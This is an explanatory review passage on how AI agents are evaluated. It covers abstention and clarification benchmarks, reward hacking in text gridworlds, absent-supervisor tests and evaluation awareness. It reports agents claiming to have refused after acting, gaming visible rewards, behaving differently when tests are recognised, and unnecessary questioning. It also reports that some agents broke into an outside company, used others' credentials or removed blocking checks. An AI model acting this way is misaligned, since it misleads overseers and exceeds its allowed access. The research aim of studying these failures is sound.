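To score each run, Liu and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken any critical action, such as sending money or deleting a file, and a second language model to judge whether the agent's final message refused or asked for clarification. On tasks that change something, an agent that should hold back passes only if it takes no critical action and also refuses or asks for clarification. On tasks that only involve providing information, the result depends only on the message.

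They ran 17 models once on each task. The table shows the percentage each got right, averaged over eight kinds of problem.

| Model | Tasks it should do | Tasks it should abandon | Both tasks in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

The top two models had almost the same paired score but made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. Models that could do a task were no more likely to hold back on its twin, and on average were slightly less likely.

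Agents did best when they lacked a tool they needed (67% of pairs correct) and worst when two sources contradicted each other (28%). On tasks where the problem appeared only after the agent had started work, the agent had already received the tool result that should have stopped it in 74% of failures, so searching further would not have helped.

The agents were also no more careful with tasks that would change something than with requests for information. In runs where they should have abandoned the task, they refused or asked for clarification 63% of the time for the first kind and 62% for the second. An agent that weighed irreversible harm would hold back more often when its actions would change something.

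The agent took the critical action and then claimed to have refused in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which it should have held back. On tasks that change something, GPT-5.1 did this about one time in ten. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three others tried to transfer 5 million dollars and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. A tester who read only the final messages would have counted the false refusals as successes, which is a good reason to score harm from the record of actions.

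Language models generated all the tasks. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. Flawed tasks could therefore explain a few of the failures but not most of them. A bigger limitation here is that nobody answers the agent's questions, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent can use an answer. It also counts refusing and asking equally, which means it measures only whether the agent stops.

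### Asking when it could act

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, found the opposite mistake. Their 4,320 written problems involve dividing up objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment and matching people to places. Each problem leaves out a preference or an aim, or sets requirements that may be impossible to meet. The model has to choose an action, ask about what is missing, or propose the permitted change to the requirements that has the lowest penalty.

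Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and one member hasn't said which of two features matters more. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should choose it without asking. If the best apartment depends on the answer, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the group's budget and commuting limits, more information about preferences won't help, and the group has to relax a requirement.

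To make this exact, let $\Gamma(p)$ be the set of acceptable actions if the full preferences are $p$. When every possible $p$ allows at least one acceptable action, the model should act if

$$\bigcap_p \Gamma(p) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one action is acceptable whatever the missing preference turns out to be. Otherwise it should ask. A solver works out the right response to every problem, so the scores don't depend on another language model's judgement.

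The rule matches a value-of-information calculation when one action is best under every candidate reward, because an answer is then worth nothing. It differs in other cases because it doesn't account for probabilities or for the reward lost by asking. The delivery robot has no route that is best whether the patches are wet or harmless, so under this rule it should always ask, even when asking loses 3 units of reward and the answer is worth only 2.4.

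Li and colleagues also used matched pairs, in which the same kind of information is missing from both problems but prevents action in only one. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in AgentAbstain, chose the right kind of response to 92.57% of the problems and got both problems right in 85.56% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it already had enough information to act. It got 14% of those problems wrong, compared with under 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors on problems where it should have acted.

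So models hold back too rarely in one benchmark and too often in the other. Newer models don't fully explain this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro acted too readily in AgentAbstain yet intervened unnecessarily on many of Li and colleagues' problems with an open aim. The settings probably matter more. AgentAbstain gives the model a job and the tools to do it, while Li and colleagues give it a written puzzle in which asking is one of the listed responses. A tester therefore can't assume that a model's readiness to ask in one setting will be the same in another.

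Even the required answer format affected the scores. Li and colleagues gave three models the same 2,160 problems with three sets of instructions. The first set used the original wording. The second specified what a valid action, question or change must contain, and the third also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model got both decisions right.

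| Model | Original instructions | Exact requirements | Exact requirements and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.74 | 89.17 | 95.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.07 | 81.67 | 88.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.35 | 91.57 | 93.98 |

The third column shows that the models asked fewer unnecessary questions when they had to write out the possibilities, which suggests that some of these questions came from not working through the possibilities. A tester who used only the original wording would have underestimated all three models.

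The original wording caused an even bigger problem for a stricter score that also checked the content of each response. GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 problems that needed a change to the requirements, but none of its answers to them passed the full check, because it never put the action where the checker looked for it. When the wording gave exact requirements, its strict score over all problems rose from 50.79% to 94.40%.

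Li and colleagues also tested what happened after the model's first response, using 540 problems that required it to ask a question or propose a change. If that response was valid, the model received feedback and then had to choose an action. GPT-6 Astra finished 99.07% of these problems correctly, compared with 99.81% when it received the feedback without having to ask. It had little trouble using the feedback, at least in short puzzles with a reliable source.

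### What a question gains

Neither benchmark measures how much a question improves the outcome. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model, a "clarifier", to decide when to question the user and what to ask. It works alongside an agent that handles retail and airline requests in τ-Bench, a simulated service. After each tool call, the clarifier can ask a question or stay silent.

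During training, the clarifier's reward for a question $Q$ with answer $A$ is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\right],$$

where $G$ is a written statement of the user's true goal, $L$ is its length, $x$ is the conversation so far, and $P$ is the probability that the clarifier's own language model assigns to the text. A question earns a positive reward if the answer makes the true goal easier to predict. Silence earns zero, so a question that only adds distracting text does worse than no question.

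Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier with a simulated user who gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because the reward would be easy to exploit if asking "Can you tell me more?" revealed the whole goal.

They then tested the clarifier with five agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The last column shows the gain in success per question.

| Agent | Success without questions | Success with the clarifier | Questions per task | Percentage points gained per question |
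|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 17.8% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 21.2% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 16.5% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 40.0% | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.7% | 0.7 | 9.1 |
| Average | 23.6% | 27.3% | 1.2 | 3.1 |

On average, then, a question was worthwhile if it cost less than about 3% of the value of a completed task. The figures for individual agents are rough, since a single airline task changes the airline success rate by 2 percentage points. Still, the two agents that succeeded most often without asking questions also gained by far the most per question, perhaps because they were better at using the answers.

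An untrained clarifier, Qwen3-8B, asked more than twice as many questions, and average success fell slightly, to 23.0%. Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions and found that success peaked at a moderate limit. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges fill the agent's record with text that distracts it.

Some agents could have gained little by asking. Qwen3-8B succeeded on only 18% of tasks when it received the user's full intention at the start, compared with 15.4% when it had the vague request and asked nothing. Complete information therefore raised its success rate by only 2.6 points, and the clarifier achieved 2.4 of them. The agent failed at most tasks for reasons that no question could fix. Testers should run this comparison first, or they may blame poor questions for failures that missing information didn't cause.

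The method needs the true goal during training, which a tester has but a company with real customers usually doesn't. It also rewards any information about the goal, even if it wouldn't change what the agent does. Lindner and colleagues' simulated robots did badly when they chose questions in a similar way. A clarifier trained to ask only when the answer would change the agent's actions might need even fewer questions.

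### Separating two kinds of doubt

An agent may be unsure because a request is vague or because the task is hard, but asking the user helps only when the request is vague. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked agents to rate both their confidence in their next action and their uncertainty about the request at each step. The uncertainty rating runs from 0 for a fully specified request to 1 for one with critical details missing, and the agent must ask if it is 0.5 or more. The method needs only extra instructions and no training.

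Matsnev tested the method on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. If an agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full original. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of needed questions that it asked. Averaged over five models, agents using the method scored 0.46 in shopping and 0.68 in household tasks, while agents that reported a single confidence score scored 0.18 and 0.39.

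These gains look less impressive next to an agent that always asks. If half the requests are vague, half of that agent's questions are needed and it misses none, so its F1 score is 0.67. On F1, the new method is much worse than always asking in shopping and about equal to it in household tasks. Accuracy is more informative because it also gives credit for staying silent when a request is clear. Always asking is right half the time, while the new method was right 49% of the time in shopping and 68% in household tasks, so it showed some judgement about when to ask only in household tasks.

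Better questions didn't lead to more completed tasks either. Average success was 10.3% in shopping, compared with 10.0% for the single-score method, and 37.3% in household tasks, compared with 41.2%, even though agents got a complete answer when they asked a justified question. Over all five of Matsnev's benchmarks, including three without deliberately vague requests, success was 27.0%, compared with 28.6%. With only 100 tasks for each combination of model, method and benchmark, small differences could be due to chance. But in the runs Matsnev inspected, agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and gave little thought to the task.

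### Language models in the safety gridworlds

In all these studies, the agent could stop or ask. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied what language models do when they can do neither, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, which have visible and hidden rewards, into text. The models saw the grid and the available moves, but no description of the task or its dangers.

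Four models played the gridworlds without any training on them. In the absent-supervisor environment, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. All four models took a shortcut that the designers wanted them to avoid, both with and without a supervisor present.

Some high scores on the hidden reward were accidental. In one environment, a safe agent accepts that an interruption may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 there because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it. A tester who looked only at the score would have called this safe behaviour.

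Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments, using only the visible reward. Their training method, GRPO, compares several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those with above-average reward. Before training, all four models performed near the bottom on both measures, so any gap that appeared afterwards came from the training.

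| Environment and model size | Visible reward after training | Hidden reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor, 7 billion | About 25 in two of three runs | About 10 in the same two runs |
| Absent supervisor, 14 billion | About 40 | About 25 |
| Boat race, 7 and 14 billion | About 22 | Near 0 |

In the boat race, the agent should complete laps, but it gets visible reward for crossing certain squares in the right direction. The trained models moved back and forth over one of these squares and never finished a lap.

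The usual fixes didn't help:

- Rewarding individual steps, instead of whole attempts, led to the same behaviour.
- Instructions to explore delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output changed nothing in the environments where training had failed, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

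Larger models didn't reliably solve the problem either, though the 14-billion-parameter runs in both environments stopped early because of their expense.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, since the models found a rewarding habit before they found the safe policy, but this explains only part of the result. In the boat race, an untrained Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned a visible reward of 24.1, barely more than the 22 that the trained models got by going back and forth. Its hidden reward was 48.4, while theirs was close to zero. If a model had happened to complete a lap during training, the small difference in visible reward would have done little to reinforce the behavior, and more practice couldn't have revealed the hidden reward.

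When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct that the goal was to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. None of their agents could ask what the goal was. An obvious next experiment is to add a reward oracle to the same environments and test whether the models query it before they settle on the shortcut.

### How far a few expert judgements go

If a model can consult an expert only occasionally, a proxy reward has to cover the rest of its training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how few expert judgements such training needs. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger language model acted as the expert and gave each piece of work a written assessment and a score.

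A copy of the model in training served as the proxy and graded most of the work. At first, training on the proxy's grades also raised the expert's scores. After a few hundred steps, the proxy's grades kept rising while the expert's scores fell, because the model had learned to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Ye and Benton therefore collected new expert assessments at intervals, used them to correct the proxy, and continued training.

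They compared the results with training on the expert's scores alone, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The table shows what share of that training's improvement each method achieved and how many times fewer expert judgements it used.

| How the expert's assessments changed the proxy | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Through better grading instructions | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
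| Through further training of the proxy | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Through further training, with a larger budget | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The first row also required some expert judgements to decide when to stop training. For research plans, better instructions did no better than leaving the proxy alone, so whether a small budget of expert judgements helps depends on how the proxy learns from them.

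The written assessments mattered more than the scores. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 steps of every update, even with the larger budget of judgements. A proxy trained only on the assessments did as well as one trained on both. A reward oracle that returns only a number may therefore be less useful to a language model than one that also returns a written explanation.

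In the experiments on grading instructions, Ye and Benton tried showing the expert the pieces of work on which the proxy's grades varied most, and those on which the proxy disagreed most with the expert, but neither method worked better than picking at random.

The study covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Its expert was a language model, which is probably more consistent than a person would be. The expert also judged only finished work, which would be too late to prevent an agent's first irreversible mistake.

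## What does a good score show about behaviour without supervision?

Suppose the delivery robot finishes its test with a high reward, few queries and no damaged floors, and its owner wants to let it work alone. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The robot did little harm in the test.
2. The test resembles the conditions in which the robot will work.
3. The robot behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking.

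If all three are true, the robot will probably do little harm unsupervised. The score is direct evidence only for the first, and it supports a weaker version of that claim than it might seem to.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the robot makes 300 deliveries and damages nothing. If it had a probability $p$ of damaging a floor on each delivery, independently of the others, its chance of a clean record would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That is 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. After $n$ clean deliveries, the upper limit is

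$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean deliveries | 95% upper limit on the rate of damage | Damaged floors in 10,000 deliveries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

Even a robot with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of damaging at least one floor over 10,000 deliveries.

The true rate may be well below the limit, or even zero, and the tester may have evidence of this from how the robot behaved rather than from the number of damaged floors. If the tester can see from the records that the robot asked about every patch, got a correct answer and followed it each time, there is little reason to expect damage while the oracle remains available.

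The tester can learn more from 300 deliveries by choosing rooms where damage is likely. A fifth of the patches are wet, and only wet ones can cause damage. If the robot passes a wet patch on all 300 deliveries without causing damage, the damage rate is below 1% for wet patches and so below 0.2% over all rooms. This works only if the tester knows which patches are dangerous and the robot doesn't work out that every patch in the test is wet.

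Other choices make the evidence weaker than the formula suggests. Suppose the 300 deliveries are ten trips through each of 30 rooms, and the robot always does the same thing in the same room. The tester has only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to 9.5%. Or suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a robot, each of which would damage 1% of floors. Each version has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 deliveries without damaging a floor, so there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A developer who keeps adjusting a robot until it passes runs a similar risk, so the final count should come from rooms the developer did not use to choose or adjust the robot.

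A clean record also rules out only the harm the tester measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into an outside company, seemingly to learn how the scorer worked. So testers need to look for harm outside the test environment too.

### When use differs from the test

The limits in the table apply only to rooms like those in the test. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld in which a very small change makes agents fail. The agent must cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal worth 50 points. After a million training steps, they moved the bridge by one cell. The two learning programs then averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points per episode. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended.

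Those agents had practised with only one layout. Practising with many would probably have helped, because a moved bridge would not have been new to them. But designers can vary only the features they think of, and the robot may meet a kind of floor they didn't include.

A larger difference is that real tasks have no programmed true reward. As Leike and colleagues point out, the true reward in such tasks exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants. An agent may therefore learn to rely on reward queries that it cannot make when it starts work.

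In the hundred rooms, a robot that asks about every patch damages nothing. When they can't ask, one such robot might take the long route and still damage nothing, while another might cross the patches and ruin 20 floors. Their records are the same while the oracle is available, so evaluators can tell them apart only by including a phase without it.

If an attendant will be there to answer the robot's questions, the test can keep its oracle, but the oracle should be as slow, as often unavailable and as often wrong as the attendant. A good score with a perfect oracle is weak evidence of how the robot will behave when it depends on a distracted attendant.

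Tests can predict an agent's behaviour in deployment fairly well if their designers base them on real use. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that evaluations of long-running agents are most useful when their tasks are similar in kind and length to those in deployment. The company had turned failures from internal use into adversarial tests, and reported that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in deployment. However, OpenAI was reporting on its own models, and such tests start from failures that someone has already seen.

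### When the supervisor leaves

An agent might act differently when it knows nobody is watching, even in familiar rooms. Leike and colleagues designed the Absent Supervisor gridworld to detect this. The agent can reach its goal by a short path over a marked tile or a longer one around it. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is one of them. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile only if the supervisor is present, but the hidden performance function subtracts the 30 points either way.

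*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version in which the short path earns 47 points before any punishment and the long path earns 41.

| Policy | Score with the supervisor present | Visible score with the supervisor absent | Hidden score with the supervisor absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the long path | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Take the long path only when supervised | 41 | 47 | 17 |
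| Always take the short path | 17 | 47 | 17 |

Scoring only the supervised episodes would give the first two policies the same 41 points. Leike and colleagues trained two programs, and both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. The language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested preferred the short path even under supervision, which is unsafe but much easier to detect.

Gallego gave language-model agents something close to a reward oracle. The agent plans its moves, learns which were dangerous, and revises its own written rules after every three episodes. The warnings come from the hidden reward, so the agent gets them whether or not the supervisor is present. After three rounds, Gemini 3 Flash scored the full 41 points in all three repetitions, though it also did so in two out of three without warnings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 17 without warnings. Its score with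 warnings is unclear, because Gallego reports 41 in the text but a median of 25 in the results table. In a separate experiment, Claude's score fell from 41 to 17 when the oracle also gave false warnings on at least 20% of harmless steps.

These results suggest that an agent can learn from very simple feedback to avoid a shortcut that its visible reward favours. They don't show what it would do with no checks at all, because the warnings were a check that continued when the supervisor was absent.

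Leike and colleagues suggest random inspection as one remedy. Suppose the agent can't see the supervisor, who is present in a fraction $q$ of episodes. The short path then earns $47 - 30q$ on average, which is less than 41 if $q$ is above 20%. With a punishment of 300, inspecting just over 2% of episodes would be enough.

Inspecting real work also gives the owner better evidence than the test does. If 300 unannounced inspections of randomly chosen deliveries find no damage, the owner can be 95% confident that the robot causes damage in fewer than 1% of deliveries, without assuming that the test resembles actual use. This works only if the robot cannot tell which deliveries the owner will inspect. Inspections also find damage only after it has happened, so the method is more suitable when anything the robot might damage, such as a carpet, can be replaced.

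### Why AI is harder to test than a car

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research, where a test crash gives a pretty good idea of a real one. He gives four reasons why it may not be:

- The *Lance Armstrong problem* is that good behaviour is hard to distinguish from well-hidden bad behaviour. The cyclist seemed unusually clean until investigators uncovered his doping.
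- The *King Lear problem* is that an AI may behave well while people have power over it and differently once it has power over them.
- The *lab mice problem* is that today's systems may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous.
- The *first contact problem* is that nobody has any experience of systems far more capable than people.

A reward-oracle test partly addresses the Lance Armstrong problem (whether an agent is safe or just good at hiding harm), since the agent can't easily conceal damage inside the environment from the tester. It doesn't address the King Lear problem (whether an agent that behaves well under human control would still do so without it), because the tester can always end the episode.

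Karnofsky compares the King Lear problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's engines switched on their emissions controls only in laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Road tests can expose such a car, but nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take control.

Karnofsky's essay said that few systems seemed to deceive their supervisors. The lab mice problem has become less of an obstacle since then, because researchers can now study models that recognise tests and change their behaviour.

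### Tests that a model can recognise

Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training two models not to take covert actions. Over 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the rate at which the models mentioned that they might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers thought this awareness probably accounted for part of the improvement. If so, the scores overstated how much the training had changed the models' behaviour outside tests.

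More direct evidence comes from experiments that make a model more or less likely to recognise a test. According to a system card that Ivanov quotes, Anthropic suppressed, in one of its models, an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary conversation, and misaligned behaviour increased moderately. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tends to elicit cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. These cheating rates come from a single task, and peralice describes the results as very tentative.

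A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better in it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI published in November 2026. They measured how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar cases from real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

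The likely reason is that many models misunderstood what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they should be resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a test score as an upper limit on how well a model behaves. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends that testers report what models think a test is about, as well as how often they suspect they are being tested.

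Testers also can't measure awareness very reliably. They usually count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones to some extent. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model referred to being tested so often. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 models and found that a model's ability to detect tests was only weakly related to most measures of how it changed its behaviour. Testers therefore can't use a single awareness score to work out how far to adjust the results.

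More realistic tests can reduce signs of evaluation awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found these signs in GPT-5.2 roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in production, while the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production. But Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that newer models notice flaws that older ones missed, such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so a test that is realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

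A language-model agent could easily recognise a reward-oracle test as a test, because hardly any real workplace has a source that deducts points for each question. To make the test more realistic, the tester can present the oracle as a busy colleague and replace the deduction with a delay. The tester can also run the same rooms with and without a line announcing a test, to see whether the announcement changes the agent's behaviour. If it doesn't, the agent may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test both times.

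### Questioning the agent

The tester could also put questions to the agent. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test, in which a few well-chosen questions establish whether an agent is fit to act. They call a policy $\pi$ *ε-value aligned* in an environment if

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \varepsilon$$

for every state $s$. Here $V^*(s)$ is the most true reward that any policy can expect from that state, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what this policy can expect. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the policy is as good as possible everywhere.

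A short test can prove that an agent meets this standard if two assumptions hold. The agent must be rational, meaning that it always chooses the best action according to its own reward function. That function must be a weighted sum of features the tester knows, such as distance travelled and floors damaged. Each answer then rules out some of the possible weights, and the agent passes if all the remaining weights lead to the right behaviour.

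Suppose that each unit of travel is worth $-t$ to the delivery robot and a ruined floor is worth $-d$. The short route is 2 units long, and the long route is 5. The tester asks which route the robot prefers when the short one goes past a patch it knows is harmless, and which it prefers when the patch is one it knows is wet. If it prefers the short route past the harmless patch, $t$ must be positive. If it prefers the long route when the patch is wet, then $5t < 2t + d$, so $d > 3t$. Every rational robot that gives these two answers will choose correctly in every room with these routes, as long as it knows which patches are wet. These assumptions let the tester draw this conclusion from two answers, without watching thousands of deliveries.

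The conclusion holds only for routes of these lengths. With the true values, $t = 1$ and $d = 20$, the robot should accept a detour of 10 extra units to avoid wet paint. A robot with $t = 1$ and $d = 4$ gives both correct answers in the test but would cross the paint instead.

Brown and colleagues found that two questions of this kind are enough to verify any rational robot in a small island gridworld. They also tried the method in a driving simulation, with tests based on a simulated person's preferences. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of these used only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

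They also proved that a tester can use just two specially built environments to check an agent across every environment with the same states and true reward. The result has limited practical use because the tester must be able to build any environment and read off the agent's entire policy in each one.

With a trained neural network, the tester can often observe only which actions it takes. Brown and colleagues showed that this can never prove exact alignment, since the agent might act differently the next time it is in the same state. Their proofs also require the agent's answers to reflect the reward it acts on. An agent that recognised the test could give the expected answers and then act on other preferences, so questioning still assumes that the agent behaves the same when nobody is checking.

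### Claims that a score supports

Scores are most useful for comparing methods. If two robots face the same rooms, oracle and query cost, the tester can say which one earned more, did less harm or asked fewer questions in those rooms. This comparison is more likely than the exact scores to hold in similar rooms elsewhere, but it can still mislead if one agent is better at recognising tests. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1 without the added announcement, and 46 points less often with it. The announcement doubled the apparent improvement but did not change the ranking.

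Scores can also expose failures. Leike and colleagues describe their gridworlds as minimal safety checks, because an agent that behaves unsafely in such simple environments is unlikely to behave safely in complicated ones. They add that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists. But as the study of warnings illustrates, a failure doesn't establish how often the agent will fail in use.

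A good score alone can't show that the agent is safe without supervision or how often it will do harm. It also doesn't show why the agent behaved well, which matters when conditions change. The model that walked into the interruption square because it mistook the square for a collectible might avoid it if someone redrew it.

An owner who wants to make those stronger claims needs other evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish tasks or removed checks that blocked their progress. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out a six-week independent review of how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

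The delivery robot's owner could do something similar on a small scale by starting the robot in rooms with cheap flooring, inspecting it without warning, and letting it onto the expensive carpets only after a long clean record.
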